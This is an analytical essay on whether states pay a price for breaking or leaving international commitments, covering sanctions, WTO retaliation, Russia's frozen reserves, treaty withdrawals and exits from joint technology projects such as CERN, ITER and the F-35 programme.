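When many states must punish together, each also has an incentive to leave the punishing to the others. Suppose ten states trade with an offender. Each one that joins an embargo loses $100 million and adds pressure worth $30 million to each of the ten. If all ten join, each is $200 million better off than if none did. But whatever the others do, a single state saves $70 million by staying out, so no state joins unless it has some other reason to. A state that stays out may also pick up the abandoned trade on good terms.

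Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that the sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 reduced its trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24 per cent, relative to its trade with other countries. They used trade figures up to 2023 and a gravity model like Rose's. The effect was strongest for the United States and Canada and weakest for Britain and Japan. It also varied within the European Union, where Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland were strict and Malta, Estonia and Latvia were not.

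Meanwhile Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey grew by more than the diversion of blocked goods would explain. Yalcin and colleagues infer that trading with Russia became cheaper for these countries, and suggest that this may have offset Russia's losses or even left it better off. They raise this only as a possibility, because their estimates are relative and wartime trade data are unreliable. India, China and Turkey also had political reasons for not joining the sanctions, and may not have wanted them to succeed.

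### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, is the best-known count of sanctions. Drawing on 174 case studies, it concluded that sanctions achieved their foreign policy goals in about a third of cases. The 1990 edition had reached a similar result, with 40 successes in 115 cases. In an essay for Cato Unbound, members of the team explained that they do not count a sanction as a success if it only satisfies public anger at home.

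Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of the 115 cases. He found that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the 40. He saw no evidence in eight others that the target had made the concession demanded. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were too unclear to judge.

Much of the gap arises because the studies address different questions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can achieve political goals without force, so he gave them no credit for weakening a state that an army then defeated. He also excluded disputes over trade and investment, where he accepted that economic pressure can be useful. His figure is therefore of little use for judging whether the threat of lost trade makes states honour commercial promises. It is more discouraging for promises about territory or weapons,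 because he found that governments and their populations will endure a great deal rather than give way to foreigners on what they see as the national interest.

Newer data have not settled the matter. Yalcin and colleagues' database lists 1,547 sanctions cases between 1950 and 2023, and classifies the outcome for each goal as total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or still ongoing. According to Exel Magazine, a Drexel University publication, the team behind the database found a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent. The rate depends partly on how one counts ongoing cases, which have multiplied because governments seldom lift sanctions. If 35 of 100 sanctions have succeeded, 35 have failed and 30 continue, the success rate is 50 per cent of finished cases but 35 per cent of all cases.

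Governments increasingly use narrow sanctions, such as travel bans and freezes on the assets of named people, which do little harm to the governments that impose them. This may explain why many sanctions last so long, even if punishers tend to relent when punishing hurts them. Narrow sanctions also seem to achieve less. The Washington research institute CNAS (2019) put the success rate of most targeted sanctions at about 20 per cent, against about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions.

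### Threats that never became sanctions

Defenders of sanctions can reply that these counts miss the best cases, because a state that expects a sanction to hurt, and believes it will come, gives way before it is imposed. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes and 60 targets back down at once. The other 40 suffer the sanctions, and ten eventually give way. A list of imposed sanctions would show a 25 per cent success rate, although targets gave way in 70 of the 100 disputes.

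In Bulow and Rogoff's model, an extreme case, the threat determines every payment and nobody ever carries it out. They quote Corazon Aquino, president of the Philippines, who said in 1987 that the threat of losing trade credit had forced her government "to relent and sign an agreement" with its creditors. Her testimony is useful, but she was defending an unpopular deal and had reason to stress how little choice she had.

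The argument is sound, but the missing cases also include failures. A government may threaten a sanction, then quietly drop it when the target ignores the threat. Another 100 such threats would lower the success rate in the example to 35 per cent. Yalcin and colleagues do not record threats, and Hufbauer and colleagues include only some, so neither count shows how large the bias is.

### Brazil's cotton dispute

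The World Trade Organization (WTO) has tried to make punishment orderly. It cannot force a member to change its laws, but if a member ignores a ruling, the WTO can authorise the complaining country to withdraw trade benefits equal in value to its own losses, usually by raising tariffs.

In 2002 Brazil complained to the WTO that American subsidies to cotton growers were depressing the world price. It won in 2004 and again on appeal in 2005, and in 2008 the WTO found that the United States had not done enough to comply. In August 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate by $147.3 million a year for some of the subsidies, plus an amount that would vary with the use of American export credit guarantees. Brazil calculated that it could retaliate by a total of $829 million for 2010.

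Higher tariffs would have hurt Brazilian firms and consumers who bought American goods. The arbitrators therefore let Brazil retaliate partly outside trade in goods, by suspending its obligations on services, patents and copyright. This kind of retaliation can benefit the punisher, because a country that stops protecting foreign drug patents can get cheaper medicines. Brazil's retaliation also threatened American companies outside the cotton industry that had influence in Washington.

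In March 2010 Brazil published a list of 102 American products, worth $591 million in yearly trade, that would face higher tariffs, and prepared measures on intellectual property for the rest of its retaliation. In April, just before the tariffs were due, the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers and adjust its export guarantees if Brazil held off. The payments stopped in 2013. In October 2014 the United States paid a final $300 million and Brazil dropped the case.

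The outcome resembles the one Bulow and Rogoff predicted. Brazil never carried out its threat, and American taxpayers, who were not part of the quarrel, paid to prevent the retaliation. Brazil got much less than it had asked for, because the United States changed its subsidies but did not abolish them. The $829 million was a limit on the trade and other benefits that Brazil could withdraw, so neither that figure nor the payment measures how much the retaliation would have hurt the United States.

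Brazil could make this threat because it was a large market. In 2000 the WTO authorised Ecuador to retaliate against the European Union over bananas by up to $201.6 million a year, but Ecuador never did. Although Benin and Chad depended far more on cotton than Brazil did, they took part in the cotton case only as third parties, and only a country that brings a case can win the right to retaliate. This rule partly avoids free riding, because each complainant acts for its own benefit, but it leaves the offender facing one opponent at a time. The system weakened further in December 2019, when the WTO's appeal body could no longer hear cases because the United States had refused to approve new judges. A losing state could then block a ruling by appealing.

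### Russia's immobilised reserves

In 2022 Western governments blocked the Russian central bank's reserves, a step American courts had refused to let creditors take against Argentina. According to Meduza's *Russia's central bank sues Belgian clearinghouse Euroclear over frozen assets* (2025), the reserves came to about €260 billion, most of them at Euroclear in Belgium. Russia was punished for invading Ukraine, not for failing to pay a debt, but the case still matters to the debt argument. Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter relies on safe savings abroad, and a state can no longer assume its savings are safe if it quarrels with the governments that host them.

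The states punishing Russia have gone furthest where it costs them least, by holding Russia's reserves and taking most of the interest. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that €204 billion remained at Euroclear at the end of September 2026. It earned €3.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, about 14 times what the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures cost the company over the same period. The European Union has received €8 billion from these earnings since 2024 to support Ukraine. Russia has retaliated in its own courts. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that a Moscow court upheld the Russian central bank's €200 billion claim against Euroclear, which Euroclear is contesting.

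Using the reserves would expose the punishers to larger losses, and they have held back. In 2025 the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine money backed by the Russian assets. Belgium feared having to face any legal claims alone, including claims under a 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union. IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets* lists that risk among the reasons European leaders decided in December 2025 to borrow €90 billion themselves instead. But they also agreed that month to immobilise the assets indefinitely. Until then the freeze had needed unanimous renewal every six months, so any one government could have ended it.

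European governments have since argued over who should pay for Ukraine. Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026) reported that four countries again pressed to use the Russian assets in August 2026. By October, however, officials in Brussels described this as the least desired option. A summit in late November ended without agreement on a further €45 billion loan. According to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026), 24 of the 27 members supported the loan, but its guarantee required all 27, and Germany insisted that every member share the cost. The leaders were due to discuss the loan again in mid-December.

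The freeze on Russian assets has not made Russia end the war. It may still help in a settlement, since Russia would presumably make concessions to recover the money, but the punishers may not agree on what to demand in return. The European Union says it will hold the assets until Russia pays reparations, while an American peace plan of late 2025 suggested that Washington and Moscow would decide how to use them, according to CER's *The Ukraine reparations loan* (2025).

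### Why distrust needs no agreement

A partner that has lost confidence in a state does not face these difficulties. Suppose a company earns $10 million from a contract if a government keeps its word and loses $30 million if it cheats. The company expects to profit only if it thinks the government is more than 75 per cent likely to keep its word. If a broken promise elsewhere lowers the company's estimate from 90 to 60 per cent, its expected profit of $6 million becomes an expected loss of $6 million. It will then refuse the contract whatever other companies do, unless the government raises that estimate or offers better terms.

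But the company reacts only to what it learns from the broken promise about its own contract. If its estimate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, it still expects to earn $2 million, and it signs. Governments that impose sanctions can choose to inflict a larger loss than distrust alone would cause, if they are willing to bear their share of it. Distrust also doesn't affect deals that require no trust. For example, a buyer that pays for Russian oil on delivery has little reason to care whether Russia keeps its treaties.

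## Do states that leave treaties pay a lasting price?

Most of the evidence on abandoned treaties concerns states that withdrew lawfully. Governments announce withdrawals but seldom admit to breaking a treaty, so what a state loses by leaving is easier to study than what it loses by cheating.

### The right to leave

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not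 foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations.

Rules on leaving treaties are hard to enforce. In October 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving a protocol that lets states take disputes about diplomatic relations to the International Court of Justice. According to *Trump Administration Announces Withdrawal from Four International Agreements* (2019), a case already before the Court prompted the decision. The protocol has no withdrawal clause, so other members could have argued that the United States had no right to leave, but nobody could have forced it to stay. Political scientists writing for the website Good Authority know of no international organisation that has refused to let a member leave, even when its founding treaty did not mention withdrawal.

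Withdrawal clauses usually require notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau of notice periods in 86 agreements, roughly seven in ten of which required more than four months. The notice period gives both sides time to bargain. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. The United States negotiated lower costs for itself and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*).

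Some security treaties also require a departing state to give a reason. Both the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let a state leave if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The state had to describe those events to the other parties but did not need their approval.

A lawful exit should damage a state's reputation less than a breach, because the state has only done what the treaty allowed. As Schmidt (2023) notes in *Damaged Relations*, a state that leaves openly when it could have cheated may even show respect for the rule that agreements must be kept.

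Partners still learn that the state will leave a treaty that no longer suits it. This matters a great deal if they must spend money for ten years before they see any return, but hardly at all if the agreement delivers its benefits within the notice period.

### How far distrust spreads

Andrew Guzman, a law professor, argued in a 2008 book that reputation is one of the main reasons states comply with international law, along with the fear that others will retaliate or stop complying too. On his account, a state with a good reputation can get more in return for its promises. Suppose a promise is worth $100 million to a partner if kept and nothing if broken. A partner who thinks the state is 90 per cent likely to keep its word will offer concessions worth up to $90 million. If a breach lowers that estimate to 70 per cent, the partner will offer at most $70 million, and anyone else who has heard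 of the breach will lower their offers in the same way.

George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has separate reputations in separate fields. They reasoned that when a state breaks an agreement, others learn only how reliable it is on agreements that become harder or easier to keep for similar reasons, and that it values no more than the one it broke. If a country misses its emissions targets because its oil industry is booming, its neighbours learn something about its other environmental promises but very little about whether it would defend an ally.

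Rachel Brewster, another legal scholar, asked whose reputation is at stake when governments change. Other states may blame a breach on the government that committed it and trust its successor. The leaders who break a treaty may also have left office before their country suffers the consequences. Suppose a country and its leader both have an annual discount factor of 0.95, but the leader has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year and ignores whatever happens afterwards. The leader's effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. A loss of $10 million in every later year has a present value of $190 million to the country but only about $32 million to the leader.

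### Broken alliances

An alliance is a promise to help in a war, so a state should care whether a possible ally has kept such promises before. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that leaders who had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances. Gibler chose to study alliances because research on crises had struggled to show that reputation mattered. One obstacle was strategic selection, in which, for example, a state seen as weak-willed may avoid the confrontations where its reputation would hurt it.

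Looking at new alliances also reduces the risk of mistaking an old quarrel for a loss of reputation. Bad relations between two allies might explain why their alliance broke down, but not why a third country then refuses to ally with the state that left. However, the weakness that led a state to abandon its ally may also have made it less useful to other potential allies.

Other states do not always learn much from a breach. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a past violation is a useful signal only if it separates reliable allies from unreliable ones. For example, a government might think a possible ally is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. In easy circumstances, a reliable ally might break its word 5 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent. After a violation, the chance that the ally is reliable would fall to 9 per cent.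 In a desperate war, the rates of violation might be 60 and 90 per cent, and the chance would fall only to 40 per cent. Tomz makes the same argument about defaults in depressions and in good years.

Governments may also care which country was harmed. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012) argue in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* that states judge a possible ally partly by how it has treated countries whose foreign policies resemble their own.

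Even so, unreliable states still find allies. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* explains this by comparing governments to investors who spread their risks. Governments tend to bring unreliable partners into alliances with several members, where one member's failure matters less, and to form more alliances to protect themselves. Part of the penalty for being unreliable is therefore getting less favourable arrangements.

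### What happens after a lawful exit

Schmidt's study of what happens after a state leaves a treaty is the most careful. He collected 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010, and found 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that still bound the others. For each year, he then counted the treaties that other states ratified and that the departing state had already ratified.

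Schmidt compared states that belonged to the abandoned treaty with similar states that did not. Suppose members ratified 2.0 such treaties a year before the exit and 1.7 after it, while non-members went from 1.5 to 1.4. The members' rate fell by 0.2 more, and this method, called difference-in-differences, attributes the extra fall to the exit.

In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties alongside the leaver than the comparison states did. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four, and members' ratifications were still below their earlier level after ten years. Schmidt counted only treaties the leaver had already ratified, so the leaver's own behaviour does not explain the gap. The leaver also ratified fewer treaties after the exit, but it did not avoid its former partners more than it avoided other states.

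The loss is modest. A typical abandoned treaty had about 25 remaining members, each of which had been ratifying 2.1 treaties a year alongside the leaver. At that rate, they would make 368 such ratifications over seven years. Schmidt's estimate implies 29 fewer, or about one fewer per member every six years. But a count of ratifications may miss some of the damage, since a state that joins the same treaty as the leaver may still share less intelligence with it or drive a harder bargain over trade.

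To avoid mistaking an earlier dispute for the effect of the exit, Schmidt matched each member with non-members that had cooperated about as much with the departing state in the four years before the exit and were similar in trade, power and type of government. He also reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier. If relations had already soured, this test should have shown a drop in cooperation before the real exit, but overall it did not. When a state left an environmental or human rights treaty, however, cooperation on economic and security matters had begun to fall beforehand, so the exit may not have caused the later decline.

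Schmidt's method could still give a misleading result if a quarrel began in the same year as the exit. A new government might announce that it was leaving a treaty and insult the other members in the same month. That would damage relations with the members more than with outsiders, and the method would attribute all of the damage to the withdrawal.

States outside the treaty did not react. Schmidt finds this hard to reconcile with a pure reputation theory, because withdrawals are public and outsiders can draw the same conclusions as members. He thinks members cooperate less because the leaver broke a commitment to them and left them with the burden. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust, while Australia and Japan, which were not parties, responded mildly.

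Outsiders may have learned little from a lawful exit. All but two of the 222 withdrawals followed the timing in the treaty's withdrawal clause, so nearly all of the leavers were using a right that everyone knew they had. Schmidt's data do not include states that stayed in a treaty but stopped obeying it, so they cannot show whether breach hurts a state more than exit does. But if outsiders seldom react to an exit, Cole and Kehoe's reputation spillover will do little to keep a state in a treaty.

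The results for the members support parts of both Guzman's view and Downs and Jones's. Exit from an economic or security treaty also reduced members' cooperation in other fields, while exit from an environmental or human rights treaty had less effect outside those fields. Exits by major powers had a larger effect than exits by other states. The effect was similar whether or not the leaver's leadership had changed, which counts against the idea that partners blame only the government that left.

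France is a possible exception. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of the treaty governing the armed forces that NATO members station in one another's countries. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations, but senior American and West German officials still sought tougher terms in the negotiations that followed, to punish France. NATO members joined fewer treaties alongside France until about 1970, when de Gaulle died, and the number had recovered by 1972. The Soviet ambassador in Paris, meanwhile, said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France.

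The allies' treatment of France was partly a direct sanction, because some officials wanted to punish it. Schmidt's figures cannot separate this motive from a sincere belief that the departing state had become a worse partner.

### Leaving an international organisation

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They regard withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tool for states that cannot get changes by other means. Governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that leave come back.

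Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, found that withdrawal was associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that had left an organisation were also less likely to win a rotating seat on the UN Security Council, and other states were less likely to sign treaties with them. The material losses were limited on average, though they tested for these losses only in economic organisations.

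Those losses may be small because states tend to leave organisations that do little for them, or whose benefits they can find elsewhere. Britain, for example, gave up much less when it left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012 than when it left the European Union. The average loss from such departures is a poor guide to what a state would lose by leaving an organisation it relied on.

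The results for investors and the Security Council may instead overstate the effect of leaving, because the reputational losses may partly reflect whatever led the state to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that states are more likely to leave when their policies have diverged from those of other members and when they are losing power. Either change could worry investors or lose a state votes even if it stayed.

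A state that leaves an international organization can sometimes return easily. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, under President Reagan. It rejoined in 2003, citing the agency's budget cuts and new hiring policies, so leaving may have helped it get what it wanted. It left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023, and gave notice in 2025 of a third departure, due to take effect on 31 December 2026. A member that expects it can rejoin has less to fear from leaving.

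### Five departures

The aftermath of five well-known withdrawals varied a great deal, although all but North Korea gave the notice that the treaty required.

| Departure | Notice given | Took effect | Notice required |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty | December 2001 | June 2002 | Six months |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | January 2003 | The next day, by its own reckoning | Three months |
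| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | December 2011 | December 2012 | One year |
| United States, Paris Agreement | November 2019 | November 2020 | One year |
| United States, Paris Agreement again | January 2025 | January 2026 | One year |

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could escape retaliation. The United States left because it wanted to build such defences against countries like North Korea. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, but three weeks before it took effect he signed a new treaty with the United States that cut both countries' deployed warheads. In 2010 the two countries signed New START, which set further limits and, as the Baker Institute notes, provided for mutual inspections.

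Russian resentment of the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty lasted longer than the break in cooperation. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2018) claimed that the withdrawal had damaged confidence between the two governments and become a serious obstacle to cooperation on other nuclear matters. That year Putin also presented it as the reason Russia had developed new weapons that could evade missile defences. The main consequence for the United States was therefore Russia's rearmament, and both countries still signed agreements when they had enough to gain. New START expired in February 2026, but by then the war in Ukraine had harmed relations far more than the ABM withdrawal had.

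North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, after inspectors suspected it of hiding nuclear material, and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

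The Security Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, and tightened them as the tests continued, until they covered most of the country's exports. These were direct sanctions for building the bomb more than for leaving the treaty. North Korea probably lost little reputation by leaving, since the inspectors had already reported that it was not complying.

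Canada left the Kyoto Protocol to avoid a breach. It had promised to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 at 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they were far above that target. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that Canada would have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars to comply. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the period ended, so Canada never formally missed its target. Other governments criticised Canada but imposed no sanctions. Canada joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, under a new government.

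Canada lost elections for a Security Council seat in 2010, a year before it gave notice of withdrawal, and again in 2020. In a study that counted only the later defeat, a weakness that Canada already had would look like an effect of the withdrawal.

The United States was out of the Paris Agreement for only 107 days the first time. When President Trump announced the withdrawal in 2017, the chair of a group of the world's poorest countries called it a betrayal, and other parties reaffirmed their commitments. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again 30 days later without penalty.

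Trump started the second withdrawal on his first day back in office. Other governments could reasonably conclude that an American promise on climate lasts only until the presidency changes party. This fits Brewster's point that partners may judge governments separately, but even partners who trusted Biden fully would have expected a later president to undo what he promised, so he had less to offer them in a negotiation.

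### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States also gave notice to the World Health Organization in January 2025 and left a year later. It had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, although Congress had made payment a condition of withdrawal when the country joined in 1948. In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of all the international organisations the country belonged to, due within 180 days (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*).

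On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 more bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. According to Good Authority, only six are formal intergovernmental organisations, the kind that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas study. These include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Some of the others, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so there is no membership to give up. The United States is staying in the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank, where it has the most influence. Still, leaving six formal organisations at once is unusual for the United States, which had previously left only 18 and never more than two in a year.

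Hacking But Legal's newsletter article *America Exits 66 International Organizations* lists the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change among the 66. The Paris Agreement was made under this 1992 treaty, and only the treaty's members can belong to it. Once the United States has left the convention, a future president could not return to Paris as quickly as Biden did, because the country would first have to rejoin the convention. American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

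It is too early to measure the effects of these withdrawals on the United States. Based on their earlier results, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect the withdrawals to harm American markets and reduce the country's influence. One penalty they found, in elections to the Security Council, cannot apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat. They also found that other states are more likely to leave after a powerful one does. For example, eight countries left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the five years after Britain did. But they suggest that the remaining members of the World Health Organization may have found it easier to agree on a pandemic treaty without the United States.

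Schmidt's estimates are hard to apply to so many withdrawals at once. They describe the first state to leave a single treaty, and partners may learn much less from the sixtieth departure than from the first. If so, the total damage to cooperation would be far smaller than 66 times his estimate. But a state that leaves dozens of bodies also disappoints many more partners, and Schmidt found that it is the disappointed partners who cooperate less.

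## What happened to states that left shared technology projects?

A state that joins a shared laboratory or weapons programme promises money and staff for many years, and its partners plan around that commitment. If it leaves, they have to replace its contribution, while it keeps whatever its engineers have learned. Departures from these projects are therefore the closest precedents for leaving a joint AI lab. In four well-known cases a state chose to leave, and in a fifth the leading partner expelled one.

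### Spain and CERN

Spain joined CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in June 1962. Its share of the budget was about 4 per cent, or 3 million Swiss francs a year, and it soon asked to pay less. According to CERN's *Spain quits*, Spain's contributions fell by 50 per cent for 1964, 35 per cent for 1965 and 20 per cent for 1966, but the finance committee rejected a request for a further 35 per cent reduction from 1967. *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023) reports that the CERN Council, which represents the member states, allowed a 20 per cent reduction for 1967 and kept Spain's dues at that level for 1968.

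In the summer of 1968, Spain asked CERN to halve its dues for the next five years and said it would otherwise withdraw. It said it could not afford its share of the budget, which was growing to pay for a new accelerator, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982). Spain had also offered to host that accelerator at El Escorial, but the site was not shortlisted. Aguilar-Benitez suspects that this grievance was mostly an excuse.

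Spain and CERN kept looking for a solution into 1969. That June, Spain told CERN that it had found none and that its withdrawal would be backdated to 31 December 1968. This apparently spared Spain any dues for the months when it was still deciding.

Leaving CERN mainly hurt Spain itself. Three researchers left the Madrid group that worked with CERN, and some of the doctoral students at CERN stayed there or moved to other laboratories. A few people, mostly students, remained in Madrid to analyse photographs of particle tracks taken at CERN. CERN kept working with them. Aguilar-Benitez credits a CERN team under Lucien Montanet with the Madrid group's survival, and says that CERN increased its support in the early 1970s.

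Spain applied to return in February 1982, and the Council agreed that June. For six years Spain would pay between 30 and 83 per cent of its normal contribution. If the percentage rose evenly, this saved Spain about 2.6 years of full contributions. The treaty took effect for Spain again on 15 November 1983, according to the *Instrumento de adhesión de 3 de noviembre de 1983 de España* (1984), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, the country's official gazette.

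Spain fell behind with its payments in 1992 and 1993, and the Council then granted it another temporary reduction. It fell behind again in 2011 and 2012, when CERN's director general said Spain owed 137 million Swiss francs. Aguilar-Benitez draws the "obvious conclusion" that Spain is not the most reliable partner. The other members presumably knew this too, but they still preferred late payments to none.

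### The United States and ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France, intended to show that nuclear fusion can release far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. In the 1990s the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States were designing it together. The United States left in 1998 over the project's projected costs and management, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003), though Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003) puts the departure in 1999. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the science committee of the House of Representatives, had argued that the design agreement lacked "well-defined and enforceable goals" and should not have been extended. The partners had not yet agreed to build the reactor, so the United States had no share of construction costs to pay.

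The other three carried on and substantially restructured the project (AIP 2006), which probably made it easier for the United States to return. On 30 January 2003, President George W. Bush announced that the country would rejoin. He said he hoped the project would help to produce commercial fusion energy by the middle of the century (Bush 2003, *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration*). Canada, which had offered a site for the reactor, welcomed the decision as a boost to its bid.

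The United States seems to have suffered no penalty for its absence from ITER. It signed the construction agreement in November 2006 with the three partners it had left and three newcomers, China, India and South Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the United States pays about 9 per cent of the construction costs and has agreed to pay 13 per cent of the operating costs. By 2023 it had contributed more than $2.9 billion. Congress had set conditions for joining, including full access to the reactor's data and no liability for cost overruns on parts made by other members.

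While it was outside ITER, the United States worked on a fusion project of its own. CORDIS's *US to pin its nuclear fusion hopes on ITER* reports that the Department of Energy was about to cancel this six-year-old project even though ITER's members were still deadlocked over where to build the reactor. The government evidently did not think the national project was a good substitute for ITER.

### France and the European fighter

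In the early 1980s France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain set out to build a fighter aircraft together. France wanted a lighter aircraft than its partners did, one that could fly from carriers and use the French M88 engine. It left in July 1985 to design its own fighter, the Rafale, according to IRSEM's *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l’Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025), a note from the French defence ministry's research institute. Air Data News' *Dassault’s stance on FCAS echoes 1980s dispute that led to Rafale* adds that France wanted to keep its fighter industry independent. The partners had begun feasibility studies only a year earlier, so France had no large development contract to break.

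After France left the joint fighter project, the other four states built the Eurofighter Typhoon. Europe therefore paid to develop two competing aircraft, and The Aviation Historian argues that the split still divides the European aerospace industry. France shared in this loss, but nobody imposed it as a punishment.

France had also quit a joint fighter project with Britain in 1967, and EurAsian Times (2026) says France has a reputation for being somewhat unpredictable in such programmes. Other governments still kept working with it. Britain tried again to develop a fighter with France in the 1980s, and the two later planned a combat drone. According to the French Senate's *Take the Tempest Programme into Account*, the drone programme ended after both countries concluded that they needed an entirely new combat aircraft.

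In 2017 France and Germany launched a new fighter programme, estimated to cost about €100 billion, which Spain later joined. Germany and Spain were among the partners that France had left in 1985. The plan for a joint fighter collapsed in June 2026 after years of disputes between the French manufacturer Dassault and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain (Brussels Signal, 2026). Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) notes that Dassault had also preferred to work alone in the 1980s.

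Germany and Spain may have remembered 1985 during these disputes, but they had still signed up. Dassault's ability to build a fighter alone more likely caused the disputes, because a company with that option has less reason to compromise.

### Australia and the French submarines

Australia's case is a looser fit because it was a customer of the French shipbuilder Naval Group rather than France's partner in a joint project. In September 2021 it cancelled a multibillion-dollar submarine order in favour of a deal for nuclear-powered submarines with the United States and Britain. The Australian Government's *Naval Group Settlement* attributes the decision to advice about what the armed forces needed.

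France recalled its ambassadors from Canberra and Washington. The dispute also threatened to wreck talks on a trade agreement between Australia and the European Union, according to AFP's *Australia agrees payout, ending France submarine spat* (2022). The talks were unrelated to submarines, and the threat to them was probably partly a direct sanction and partly the result of lost trust.

In June 2022 a new Australian government agreed to pay Naval Group €555 million, about 830 million Australian dollars, to get out of a submarine contract. France's defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said the agreement allowed the two countries "to turn a page". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed the row on how his predecessors had handled the decision and said relations had recovered, according to SWZ Maritime's *Australia pays Naval Group €555 million to get out of submarine contract* (2022). The worst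 of the quarrel had lasted about nine months.

Albanese's Labor Party had accepted the cancellation while in opposition and did not reverse it in office. France reconciled with a government that kept the same decision but had not announced it. This fits Brewster's point that partners may blame a particular government for a breach. The payment may have helped too, much as partial repayment helped defaulting governments regain credit. The change of government and the payment came within a few weeks of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

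### Turkey and the F-35

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35, an American-led programme to build a stealth fighter. Turkey had become a development partner in 2002 and committed $175 million, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. It planned to buy 100 of the jets, and Turkish manufacturers produced more than 900 of the components. But in 2017 it agreed to buy S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. The first shipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and the United States announced the removal five days later.

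The Pentagon feared that Russia could use the S-400 to gather intelligence on the F-35. Excluding Turkey for this reason was self-protection, like a company refusing to deal with a government it no longer trusts. Turkey disputed the risk, and its Foreign Ministry complained in *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) that Turkey's proposal for a working group involving NATO had gone unanswered.

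In December 2020 the United States went further, announcing a ban on American export licences for Turkey's defence procurement agency, an asset freeze on the agency's president, and visa restrictions on him and other officers (Pompeo 2020, *The United States Sanctions Turkey*). These were direct sanctions under a law that penalises major arms deals with Russia, and the asset freeze did nothing to protect the stealth fighter's secrets.

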